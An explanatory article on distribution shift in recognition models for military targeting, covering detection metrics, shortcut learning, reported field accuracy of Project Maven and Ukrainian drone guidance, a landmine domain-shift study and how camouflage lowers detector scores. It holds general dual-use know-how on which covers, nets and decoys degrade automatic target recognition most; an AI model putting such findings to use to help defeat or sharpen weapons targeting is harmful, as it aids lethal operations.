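# Distribution shift in recognition models deployed in contested environments

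## What is a recognition model, and what changes when someone is trying to defeat it?

A recognition model is a trained model that locates objects in sensor data, such as photographs, thermal images or radar returns, assigns them to classes, or does both. Civilian models count apples in orchards and find pedestrians in front of cars. Military models find tanks, launchers and ships, a task engineers have long called automatic target recognition. Developers measure a model's accuracy on data much like its training data, but the data in use often differ. This difference is called distribution shift. Snow or a new camera can cause it. In a contested environment, where an adversary acts to make recognition fail, people cause it deliberately. They hide vehicles under nets, put out inflatable copies, and change their methods once they have learned what the model gets wrong.

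### From pixels to a report

A detector is a recognition model that both locates and classifies objects. It receives a photograph of a tank at the edge of a wood, say 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high, as a grid of brightness values. Layers of filters, with weights fixed in training, convert this into a coarser grid of features, where each cell holds a few hundred numbers describing the edges, textures and shapes around that spot. For an image of this size, *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) places nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three proportions, at each cell of a 60-by-40 grid, about 20,000 in all. For each box, the network computes a score for whether it holds any object and a correction to the box's edges. Many boxes cover the same tank, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and discards those that overlap it heavily. This leaves about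 2,000 candidates, and the best 300 go to a second stage, which scores each one for every class on the model's list.

Newer detectors need fewer steps. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of detectors that predict boxes and class scores in a single pass. One branch produces 8,400 candidates per image and still needs the clean-up step. The other, trained to give one box per object, produces at most 300 detections and does not need that step. YOLO26 also fixes a fault that matters for distant vehicles. In earlier versions, an object smaller than the spacing of the feature grid could fall between the grid points and contribute nothing to training.

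Military systems have a similar layout. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of a textbook on automatic target recognition, describes a prescreener that picks out anomalies and a classifier that rejects clutter and assigns a class to the rest. Either way, the output is a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Somebody sets a reporting threshold, and the system passes on only the boxes that score above it.

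### What the scores count

Suppose a test set holds 100 real vehicles and the threshold stands at 0.5. With made-up counts, the result might look like this:

| | Model reports a vehicle | Model reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Real vehicle | 75 correct reports | 25 misses |
| Background or decoy | 50 false alarms | no natural count |

Recall is the share of real vehicles that the model reports, here 75 of 100, or 75%. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, here 75 of 125, or 60%. The last cell has no number because an image has no set number of places where a vehicle is absent. Engineers therefore count false alarms per image, per square kilometre or per hour. Even these counts need rules. *Definitions and Performance Measures* notes that one rock in a video can produce 30 false alarms a second.

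Raising the threshold to 0.8 might reduce the false alarms to 5, but also reduce the number of vehicles found to 45. Lowering it to 0.2 might let the model find 95 vehicles, but with 285 false alarms. Moving the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once, and the right setting depends on how much harm each error does. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a detector for British mammals, sets the threshold at 0.62, where precision and recall balance best, but suggests 0.75 to 0.85 for users who cannot tolerate false alarms. Similarly, a gunner short of ammunition would want a higher threshold than a convoy commander worried about an ambush.

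Average precision (AP) combines all the thresholds in one number. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) gives the usual formula:

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

Here Rₙ and Pₙ are recall and precision at the n-th threshold. For the three settings above, from strict to lax, the sum is 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.25, or about 0.64. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this sum over all classes, often given on a scale from 0 to 100. A report counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box by enough. Overlap is usually measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs, averages the score over ten overlap requirements from 0.50 to 0.95. The YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5 on COCO. A score of 50 does not mean that a model misses half of the objects, because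 the score also depends on precision and on how closely the boxes match.

A detector's mAP does not give its failure rate in the field, because mAP averages over confidence thresholds, while a fielded detector runs at one fixed threshold. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) notes this reliance on a fixed threshold and argues for choosing it more carefully. *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) shows three detectors with identical average precision and very different faults. In *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026), the detector with the highest mAP produced 920 false alarms at the chosen threshold, more than a rival with a lower mAP. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) found that scores averaged over thresholds give too little weight to the range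 that matters for safety. Vision-language models, which take images and text together, may return boxes without confidence scores, in which case they have no mAP. *WasteBench* (2026) therefore judges them by precision and recall at their single operating point.

Recall comes closer, since one minus recall is a miss rate, but only for the test images and under the scorers' rules. *Definitions and Performance Measures* lists circumstances in which scorers may excuse a miss, including when the target is mostly obscured or under camouflage netting, which are circumstances an adversary arranges. Scorers also usually count the same vehicle in two images as two targets, whereas a commander wants to know whether the system found the vehicle at all.

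Precision has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how many vehicles there are to find. A detector that finds 75 of 100 vehicles and raises 50 false alarms has a precision of 60%. If the same ground held only 20 vehicles, the same detector would find 15 of them and still raise 50 false alarms. Its precision would fall to 23%, even though the model hadn't gotten worse.

### When test data and field data differ

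Write x for an image, y for what is truly in it, and P(x, y) for the probability of that pair. Developers usually shuffle one collection of labelled images and split it into a training part and a test part. This makes both parts samples from one distribution, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain. The test score is a fair forecast for the field if field images come from that distribution as well, that is, if P(x, y) is the same in both places. Ordinary testing takes this for granted. The joint distribution splits in two ways:

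P(x, y) = P(y) P(x | y) = P(x) P(y | x)

González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, sort shifts by which of these factors changes. In covariate shift, the appearance of the data, P(x), changes while P(y | x) stays the same. A snow-covered tank looks different from the tanks in a summer training set, but anyone looking at the picture would still label it a tank. A damaged sensor or a change in lighting has the same effect.

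Class frequencies, P(y), can also change while the distribution of images within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. If a developer trains a model on equal numbers of tanks and trucks, and it is then used on a supply road with one tank for every hundred trucks, its scores will be wrong even though the tanks look the same as they did in training. By Bayes' rule, an image that is nine times as likely among tanks as among trucks has a 90% probability of being a tank under the training mix, but a probability of 9/109, or about 8%, on that road.

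Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the relation between appearance and class. The textbook chapter mentions the T-72, a tank that both an enemy and a NATO army may field. If the class is "enemy tank", an image that always showed an enemy tank in training may show a friendly one once an ally arrives with the same vehicle, and a sharper image would not help the model tell them apart.

Real shifts seldom fit a single category. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics consider the assumption of a purely covariate or purely class-frequency shift too narrow for common tasks, and it analyses shifts that combine the two. Suppose, for example, that an adversary places one perfect decoy beside every real tank. This changes the class frequencies, because the scene now holds more objects that are not tanks. It also changes the appearance of the non-tank class, since part of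 it now looks like tanks. An image that almost certainly showed a tank before now shows one only half the time, and on those objects no model working from the image alone can do better than chance.

A threshold chosen before the shift offers little protection against missed detections after it. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviewed two studies of detectors on unfamiliar or foggy road scenes. It concluded that the harm at the operating threshold comes mainly from objects the detector misses, and that a threshold tuned on data similar to the training set does not guarantee any particular miss rate after the shift.

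### Shortcuts

A model trained to recognise vehicles often relies on something other than the vehicle, such as the background, and can fail when that changes. Training favours any rule that separates the classes in the training images. Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut if it does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. In their toy example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes, so it did no better than guessing once the positions changed. A randomly split test set could not have exposed this, because position predicted class there too.

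Real cases include models that fail to recognise cows away from grass, and a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image. Similarly, if every enemy truck in a training set is green, stands on a dirt road and has the same letter painted on its door, a model could learn to recognise enemy trucks by any one of those features.

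Some of the clearest measurements of how much recognition models rely on background come from radar. MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years, and networks score about 99% on it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the centre of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the remaining 16-pixel frame of ground. The network still identified the vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types recorded in several scenes, the network reached 63.3% without the vehicle, compared with 2.5% for guessing. A network pretrained on radar images relied on the background even more than one pretrained on photographs.

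On scenes absent from training, the background became a handicap. Accuracy was 22.8% with the full image and 30.8% when everything except the vehicle and its immediate surroundings was blanked out. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) had already argued that networks overfit to the ground around the vehicles and that MSTAR's correlated backgrounds normally hide this overfitting.

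Gaps in the training data can also create a shortcut. Shaya trained networks on radar images taken at two depression angles (how steeply the sensor points down), 45 degrees apart, and left out ten of the forty vehicle types at one of them. At that angle, the networks named the missing types correctly 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when every type was missing there. They labeled 89.5% of the images of missing types as types that did have training images at that angle. The networks had probably come to use the way images look at that angle as a clue to the vehicle type. An operator would see the name of a known vehicle, with no sign that training data was missing.

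### Snow, a new camera and an adversary

Snow falls regardless of how well a detector handles it, so testers can photograph vehicles over a few winters, estimate how often it snows, and weight their results accordingly. A new camera on one's own aircraft is easier to prepare for, because the owner knows the date of the change and can record test images beforehand. An adversary, by contrast, chooses a change because it causes errors. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, which deals with camouflaged military vehicles. Earlier studies that used generated images to adapt detectors dealt with natural shifts, such as differences between farms, whereas soldiers apply camouflage to make detection harder.

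When no one is trying to defeat a recognition model, its overall error rate is an average over conditions, weighted by how often each occurs. A well-informed adversary pushes the rate towards that of the worst condition within reach. Suppose a detector misses 2% of vehicles in the open and 40% of vehicles under trees, and that 1% of the vehicles in the test are under trees. The overall miss rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 2.4%. That figure holds if the opponent parks under trees as often as in the test. An opponent who discovers the weakness can park every vehicle under trees and raise the miss rate to 40%, even though the test included both conditions and measured them correctly.

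How close an adversary gets to defeating a recognition model depends on what they know and what they can do, and a threat model describes both. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) defines it by the adversary's goal, knowledge of the system and ability to alter the data, often with a limit on the number or total size of the changes. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) also considers whether the attacker can corrupt the training data or can only act on a finished model. For example, a tank crew might have nets and paint and know only that drones fly overhead. An engineering unit that has recovered a drone, copied its recognition model and can test patterns on it is a far more dangerous adversary. Good results against the crew are weak evidence that the model would hold up against the engineers.

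Testers describe the rest of the situation through operating conditions, the factors that may affect a system's performance. *Definitions and Performance Measures* includes among these factors the state of the target, the sensor and its viewing angle, the background and atmosphere, the system's own settings, and interactions such as a vehicle beside a tree line. Testers sort images into bins by condition and can report a result for each bin. A system's operating envelope is the set of conditions in which it is approved for use.

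Parts of an envelope are easy to enforce. An aircraft records its viewing angle, and Shaya proposes sending an image to a human analyst whenever that angle is far from the nearest reference images for a candidate class. An operator cannot enforce "no decoys present" in the same way, because they will not know when a good decoy is there. The textbook chapter lists ignoring an enemy's countermeasures, decoys and changes of tactics among the faults that stop a test result from carrying over to operations.

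## How far does accuracy fall between the test set and the field?

In controlled tests, a recognition model can lose a few points of accuracy or most of its score in new surroundings. Military experience also suggests large drops, but armed forces rarely publish a test score and a field score for the same model, so outsiders usually cannot calculate the drop. Many of the figures that armed forces do publish measure something else, such as how often a drone hits its target.

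### An Air Force experiment and Project Maven

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) picked up in December 2021, reports an account of an experimental target recogniser by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer. The program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, although its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%.

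The 90% was the program's confidence, and there is no score for the original conditions, so the two figures don't show a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. The story also omits the number of images and whether a missed missile and a mislabelled one both counted as errors. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles changed together, so nobody can tell from the account which of them lowered the accuracy.

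Simpson found the misplaced confidence more worrying than the low accuracy. If wrong answers score as high as right ones, raising the reporting threshold removes right answers along with wrong ones, and the scores don't show that conditions have changed.

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time, and 30% of the time in snow. Soldiers did so 84% of the time. These figures come from Bloomberg's reporting, repeated by York (2024) in *NYT*, an article for the Kyiv Independent.

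If these figures are shares of real tanks found, Maven missed about 40% of them overall and 70% in snow, while soldiers missed 16%. York does not report who made the comparison, how many images it used, or how many false alarms either side raised. York also gives no separate figure for soldiers in snow. They may have done worse there too, since snow can hide a tank, so the figures don't show how much of Maven's drop was due to the model.

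The training data may be part of the explanation. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Maven, said in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that its models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. Staff gathered more satellite images, including some of the column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and had the models retrained overnight. York gives no date for the measurements, so the 30% could describe models from before or after the retraining.

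Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Its precision was therefore below 50%, though its recall could have been high or low. The early software could still be useful. During one raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

Newer accounts of Maven mostly describe its speed and reach. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the software helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. It estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users but gives no figure for recognition accuracy. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, describes Maven's accuracy as high in *GEOINT Artificial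 Intelligence*. The models have probably improved since 2024, but outsiders have little way to check. As Kraus notes, the programme's budget is secret and the government has exempted it from freedom-of-information requests for years.

Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on US drones, although models trained on images of Chinese ships could sometimes recognise a destroyer. She also blamed late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting software to many kinds of drone, so the failure is only partly evidence about how well the models recognise targets.

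### Drone guidance in Ukraine

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Smart weapons* that Avengers Labs, a government platform for training military recognition models, detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in battlefield video streams. This is a recall figure, measured against equipment that appears in the video and that somebody has presumably identified. A hidden vehicle that neither the model nor the labeller detected would not count as a miss. The ministry gives no false-alarm rate, without which 70% is hard to judge.

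Avengers Labs also has an advantage over a newly deployed model, because its developers work from 5 million labelled battlefield frames, most from the same combat system that carries the video, and keep adding new ones. The 70% is therefore closer to a score on familiar data than to a measurement of accuracy after a large shift.

Ukraine compared guidance systems from seven companies in a trial that the OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026) dates to September 2026. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Companies had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that six of the seven passed and were recommended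 for procurement.

This test covered the whole task and used a common pass mark, which makes it stronger evidence than most public claims have. But it was small, with at most 21 flights. If attempts are independent, a system that hits half the time has a 50% chance of passing, and one that hits 70% of the time has a 78% chance. All the companies flew a single scenario, and the ministry's description mentions no nets, decoys or bad weather. A failed attempt is also weak evidence of poor recognition, because the drone might have identified the vehicle correctly and then flown past it.

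Combat success rates reflect more than recognition accuracy. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the success rate of drone strikes at around 10 to 20% under manual control and 70 to 80% with autonomous navigation. Much of the gain comes from no longer needing a skilled pilot or a radio link that the enemy can jam, so even a drone with mediocre recognition could benefit greatly.

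The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. CSIS describes it as a three- to fourfold improvement, but the ranges it gives work out to anything from 3.5 to 8 times. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites an unnamed Ukrainian official who told Reuters that hit rates for manually controlled drones had fallen to 30 to 50%. A rate of 70 to 80% would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as high as that. The two baselines may cover different drones, months or parts of the front.

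These hit rates also mostly describe vehicles that a person had already picked out. The Ukrainian ministry says that a human operator makes the final decision on each target, after which the drone can lock on and continue by itself. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that target recognition is routine on Ukrainian drones, but that no army has fielded a fully autonomous one. The statistics may therefore leave out well-camouflaged vehicles that operators never spotted, and may count strikes on good decoys as successes.

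There have now been enough AI-guided strikes to estimate field accuracy much better. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet munitions in three months, most of them with AI guidance. The ministry reports that successful AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold since the beginning of the year, but more launches alone could explain the increase. Full records of each munition's intended target and what it hit would resolve much of the uncertainty, but Ukraine has good reason to keep them secret.

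### A controlled measurement with landmines

Outside researchers can measure the fall directly if they have labelled images from two places. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) did this for surface landmines in *SULAND_v2*, using 33,771 images of inert or imitation mines of two types, the PFM-1 "butterfly" and the PMA-2 "starfish". They trained 35 detectors on images from Italy, where the mines lay on grass and gravel, and tested them on other Italian images and on 4,436 images from the United States. The American images differed in terrain, vegetation, slope, viewpoint, distance, and the size and colour of the mines.

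The study set each detector's reporting threshold on Italian validation images and kept it for the American images. The recall figures therefore show how a detector would perform if a team tuned it at home and used it abroad. All 35 detectors did worse on the American images, though by very different amounts. The table shows five of them, with mAP calculated at an overlap requirement of 50%.

| Detector | mAP, Italy | mAP, US | Rank, Italy | Rank, US | Recall, Italy | Recall, US |
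|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 90.8 | 47.0 | 1 | 15 | 84.7% | 39.7% |
| YOLO11-Large | 90.6 | 52.9 | 2 | 6 | 84.3% | 43.0% |
| RF-DETR-Large | 88.0 | 79.9 | 18 | 1 | 80.5% | 67.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 86.5 | 74.6 | 23 | 2 | 78.5% | 57.5% |
| RT-DETR-Large | 80.9 | 22.2 | 29 | 34 | 74.9% | 21.5% |

YOLOv12-Small ranked first in the Italian test, missing 15% of the mines, but it missed 60% in the United States. The five best detectors on the American images had ranked 18th, 23rd, 26th, 27th and 33rd in Italy. Faster R-CNN, a design from 2015, beat every newer YOLO model on the American images. Differences of two or three points at the top of the Italian ranking were thus a poor basis for choosing a detector to use elsewhere.

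Misses increased more consistently than false reports. The largest D-FINE model's precision rose from 91% in Italy to 98% in the United States, but its recall fell from 76% to 36%. Someone who checked only its reports would have thought it was working better in the United States. Precision rose partly because about four in five of the American images contained a mine, compared with roughly a quarter of the Italian test images. As the previous section explained, precision tends to rise when there are more targets to find.

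Faulty labels can look like distribution shift too. In the original version of the dataset, the American labels had the two mine types swapped. Five YOLOv8 detectors trained and tested on that version averaged 10.1 mAP on the American images. When Lekhak and colleagues corrected the swap and rescored the same predictions, the average rose to 35.0. They then relabelled the whole dataset and retrained the models, which brought the averages to 87.5 in Italy and 42.9 in the United States. The score still fell by about half between the two countries, but the faulty labels had made the fall look much worse. People outside a classified programme cannot check its labels for such errors.

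The experiment covers two mine types and one change of country, and too many conditions changed at once to identify the cause of the fall. Lekhak and colleagues describe an earlier mine study with a similar pattern. Accuracy was 99.3% on a test set that the researchers had only partly withheld from training and 71.5% on one they had withheld completely, so the error rate rose about fortyfold. Neither study included an adversary who watched the detector and chose where to put the mines.

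### Do larger or more general models close the gap?

Using a larger model did not by itself close the gap in the landmine study. Within the YOLO26 family, the score in the United States rose from 23.5 for the smallest model to 47.7 for the largest. But the largest YOLO11 scored 43.8, while the next size down scored 52.9, and the largest YOLOv12 did worse than the small one. The strongest evidence that size helps comes from RF-DETR, whose larger version has about four times as many parameters as the base version. It scored 79.9 in the United States, against 60.0 for the base version, although the two were only 3 points apart in Italy. Each model was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

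RF-DETR-Large also needs more computing power, which matters for any model that has to run on a small drone. On the same data-centre chip, it processed 22 images a second, compared with 401 for YOLOv12-Small.

RF-DETR builds on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network trained on unlabeled images. This may be why it performed better, but the study did not test that explanation. Broad pretraining also did not guarantee success. YOLO-World, which was trained to connect parts of images with words before its landmine training, scored between 41.7 and 51.3 on the American images, about the same as many ordinary YOLO models.

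Vision-language models are another option, because they can often name an object without training on the task. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research institute, tested this on military vehicles in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They cropped 289 images of vehicles from three public videos from Ukraine and used a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to assign each to a class such as truck or self-propelled artillery. Accuracy was 81% on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third.

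Alblas and colleagues attribute the differences to video quality. A commander who had tested the model on the first and third videos would have had no reason to expect 45% on the second. The figures also exclude errors in finding the vehicles, which were located and cropped before CLIP classified them. The videos were public, so some may have been in CLIP's training data.

Frames from one video often show the same vehicle repeatedly, so 289 pictures can amount to far fewer independent tests. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (2026), a benchmark of aerial images, has 18,187 views of only 325 vehicles. It sorts the views by camera angle, from 30 degrees below the horizontal to straight down. It scores brand and model recognition on single images and also by a vote over all views of a vehicle at a similar height or angle. The score based on voting is closer to what a drone crew needs.

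A change of viewpoint is also difficult for general-purpose models. *Front-to-Back* (Mots'oehli and Babeli, 2026) tested seven vision-language models on matching a car seen from the front with the same car seen later from behind, given at least three candidates. In 500 examples from South African roads, the best model was right 76.6% of the time. A simpler system that only compares image features was right 74.0% of the time, a difference of 13 examples, too small to be statistically clear. The 25 human participants were substantially more reliable than the models.

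The newest general models are improving quickly at vision but are still inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. To pass a family, a model must answer each variant correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single tries right and passed 90.2% of the families that tested vision, compared with 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 62.4% of the vision families, and the weakest model passed 4.1%.

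Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers. Most were misjudged positions or directions and wrong counts, and about one failed case in six involved an object that was partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over. Longer reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its pass rate from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic families, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

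Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed, which makes the models look worse than they would on ordinary pictures. These percentages therefore don't estimate how often the models would misidentify a tank. Human raters also made mistakes, individually answering 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly.

Asking a model the same question again can fail to catch a mistake. About half of the shortfall in family pass rates came from questions that a model got wrong on all six of its recorded tries, so repetition would not have helped there. Asking a different model can fail too. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 tries across all the models, while the other three variants produced only 11 failures in total.

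## How much does camouflage reduce recognition?

In a test by Stein and colleagues at TNO, camouflage cut a detector's score on military vehicles from 86.6 to 56.8 mAP. Branches and nets, which hide a vehicle's shape, lowered the score far more than covers that follow it. Adding artificial camouflage to the training images recovered a little under half of the loss. The test used close-up photographs, so most of the errors were probably misidentifications of vehicles the detector had found. In a trial with small camouflaged vehicles seen from a drone, single-sensor detectors missed 38% to 48% of them.

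These results cover conventional camouflage, such as paint, nets and branches, designed mainly to hide objects from human observers and heat sensors, but not patterns computed to defeat a particular model.

### What camouflage does to a detector

Camouflage can disrupt any of a detector's steps: computing features, picking out boxes or assigning classes.

The simplest effect of camouflage is to lower contrast. The filters that produce the features respond to differences between neighbouring pixels, and a green tank on grass gives them only weak edges. The boxes around it then score low, and the detector misses it. The contrast between the tank and the ground beside it matters most, and lowering contrast across the whole picture does little harm. In *COD10K-C*, Sayem (2026) tested SINet-v2, a network that outlines camouflaged objects, on 2,026 pictures, mostly of animals. Its Dice score, which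 measures from 0 to 1 how well the predicted outline matches the true one, was 0.734 on the original pictures, 0.729 with lower contrast across the whole picture, and 0.730 with artificial fog. Motion blur, which smears edges, cut the score to 0.549.

Covering parts of a vehicle mainly harms classification. A detector may still find a tank with branches over its barrel and wheels, but the branches hide the details that distinguish one type from another. The detector may also draw its box around only the visible part, and that box then counts as an error because it overlaps too little with the true one. With enough cover, the detector misses the tank because no box scores high enough.

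Bold patches that cut across an object's edge can break up its outline, making it look like several unrelated pieces. This makes it harder for the network to place a bounding box, because no single box seems to contain a whole object. New paint or fabric also changes the surface texture. If the network learned to recognise a vehicle partly by its texture, it may detect the vehicle but misclassify it.

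In a thermal image, insulation or a special coating can bring a vehicle's apparent temperature close to that of the ground. The model then has too little contrast to extract useful features, as with a low-contrast photograph. Tests on small drones show how much low thermal contrast can matter, even without camouflage. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), a small YOLOv8 detector missed 31% of drones under ordinary conditions and 70% in images labelled for thermal crossover, where target and background look about equally warm. A larger version's miss rate rose from 23% to 56%.

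Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025), in *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, varied the colour, pattern and shading of clothing separately. They pasted a person in eight suits into a photograph of sandy bushland and one of Amsterdam, and recorded how confidently a small, older detector, YOLOv4-tiny, reported a person. Its confidence averaged 0.63 when the suit's colours came from the surrounding scene and 0.77 when they came from the other scene. Pattern made a bigger difference, with confidence averaging 0.85 for plain suits and 0.55 for suits with an irregular, blotchy pattern. Shading that made the arms and legs visible raised the detector's confidence at close range, but not far away, where such details disappear.

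One high-contrast pattern hid the person better up close than at a distance, probably because its dark patches seemed to cut off parts of the body. The pattern worked less well on six human observers than on the detector, although both generally had trouble with the same images (rank correlation 0.76). Armies therefore can't assume that a net tested on soldiers will work equally well against a model, or the reverse. The experiment measured confidence rather than misses and used one pasted figure in two scenes, so its results are better evidence of the relative size of the effects than of performance in the field.

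### Fifteen vehicle types and three kinds of cover

Stein and colleagues measured the combined effect on real vehicles. They trained the detector MM GroundingDINO on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types. They could find photographs of camouflaged vehicles for only seven of the types: the M1A2, Leopard 2 and T-90 tanks, the CV90 infantry fighting vehicle, the PzH 2000 and M109 howitzers, and the Fennek scout car. The test set had 303 photographs of these types with camouflage and, for comparison, 190 without. They trained each version of the detector three times and averaged the scores.

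The score fell from 86.6 to 56.8 mAP overall, but it varied widely by type of cover. It was 54.1 for vehicles under foliage, 60.4 under nets, and 75.4 under multi-spectral covers, which are designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor.

Covers that hide shape reduce recognition more because these vehicles differ mainly in shape. Six of the seven types have a hull, turret, barrel and tracks, so a detector has to tell them apart by the proportions and details of those parts. Branches and nets hide the parts and break up the outline. A multi-spectral cover changes the surface but leaves most edges and contours visible.

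The gap between covers may be smaller than it looks. Stein and colleagues found photographs of multi-spectral covers on only four vehicle types (the M1A2, Leopard 2, CV90 and Fennek). The Fennek, the only one of the study's seven vehicles without a turret and tracks, is one of four types in this group but one of seven in the others. The study gives no uncamouflaged score for these four types alone, so part of the difference could arise because they are easier to recognize. Ordinary photographs also can't show how well the covers work against thermal cameras or radar, which is much of the reason for buying them.

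Most of the vehicles were large and close to the camera, and the difficulty was identifying their type. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) used the same 15 types with a different detector, RF-DETR. Its mAP was only 2.4 to 6.6 points lower when averaged over stricter overlap requirements than when measured at 50% alone, so the boxes were already accurate and most of the remaining errors were in classification. Camouflage might therefore cause a much smaller loss than the headline figure suggests for someone who only needs to know that an armoured vehicle is present, though the full loss would apply to someone who needs to tell a Leopard 2 from a T-90.

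Photographs from the web also leave out the best camouflage, because people tend to publish pictures in which they can see the vehicle, and a tank that nobody noticed won't appear in a collection labelled by type. The test set has only about 13 foliage photographs per type, so one more error changes the recall for that type by about 8 percentage points. The study's error ranges come from repeated training on the same data, so they don't include the uncertainty from having so few test photographs. Stein and colleagues tested only one detector, and another design might lose more or less.

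### Adding camouflage to the training images

Real photographs of camouflaged vehicles are scarce, so Stein and colleagues made artificial ones. They gave two image-editing models, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2 Dev, their uncamouflaged training photographs and written instructions to add foliage, netting or a multi-spectral cover without changing the vehicle or scene. The foliage included branches, hay and moss, and the netting included tarpaulins and hessian. This produced 1,080 edited images, which they mixed with the originals to train the detector, so that a quarter of the training images were edited.

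For comparison, the team covered 20% to 40% of each original photograph with evenly spaced black bars at a random angle. The bars don't resemble any army's camouflage, but they hide parts of the vehicle. If realism added nothing, the bars should have worked as well as the edited images.

| Training images | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
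| Originals only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With Flux edits | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| With Qwen edits | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| With fine-tuned Qwen edits | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

The bars raised the overall camouflaged score by 5.8 points and the Qwen edits by 13.1. Training on partly hidden vehicles could therefore account for a little less than half of the gain from Qwen, and realistic appearance for the rest. Using bars and Qwen edits together gave 69.9 again, which suggests that the detector learns nothing from the bars that it doesn't already learn from the edited images.

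Realism mattered most for foliage, where Qwen beat the bars by 15.6 points. Qwen led by 6.3 points for netting and had no lead for multi-spectral covers. Poor realism can be worse than none, since Flux followed the editing instructions less closely and did slightly worse overall than the bars.

The advantage of realism also depended on the share of artificial training images. At one half, the Qwen version scored 61.5 on camouflaged vehicles and the black-bar version 62.8. At three quarters, Qwen led again by 63.8 to 57.8, and with no original images the two were about equal. Stein and colleagues had no separate camouflaged images for choosing the mixture, and they highlight the 25% version because it scored best on the test photographs, so a new set of photographs might give a smaller gain than 13.1 points.

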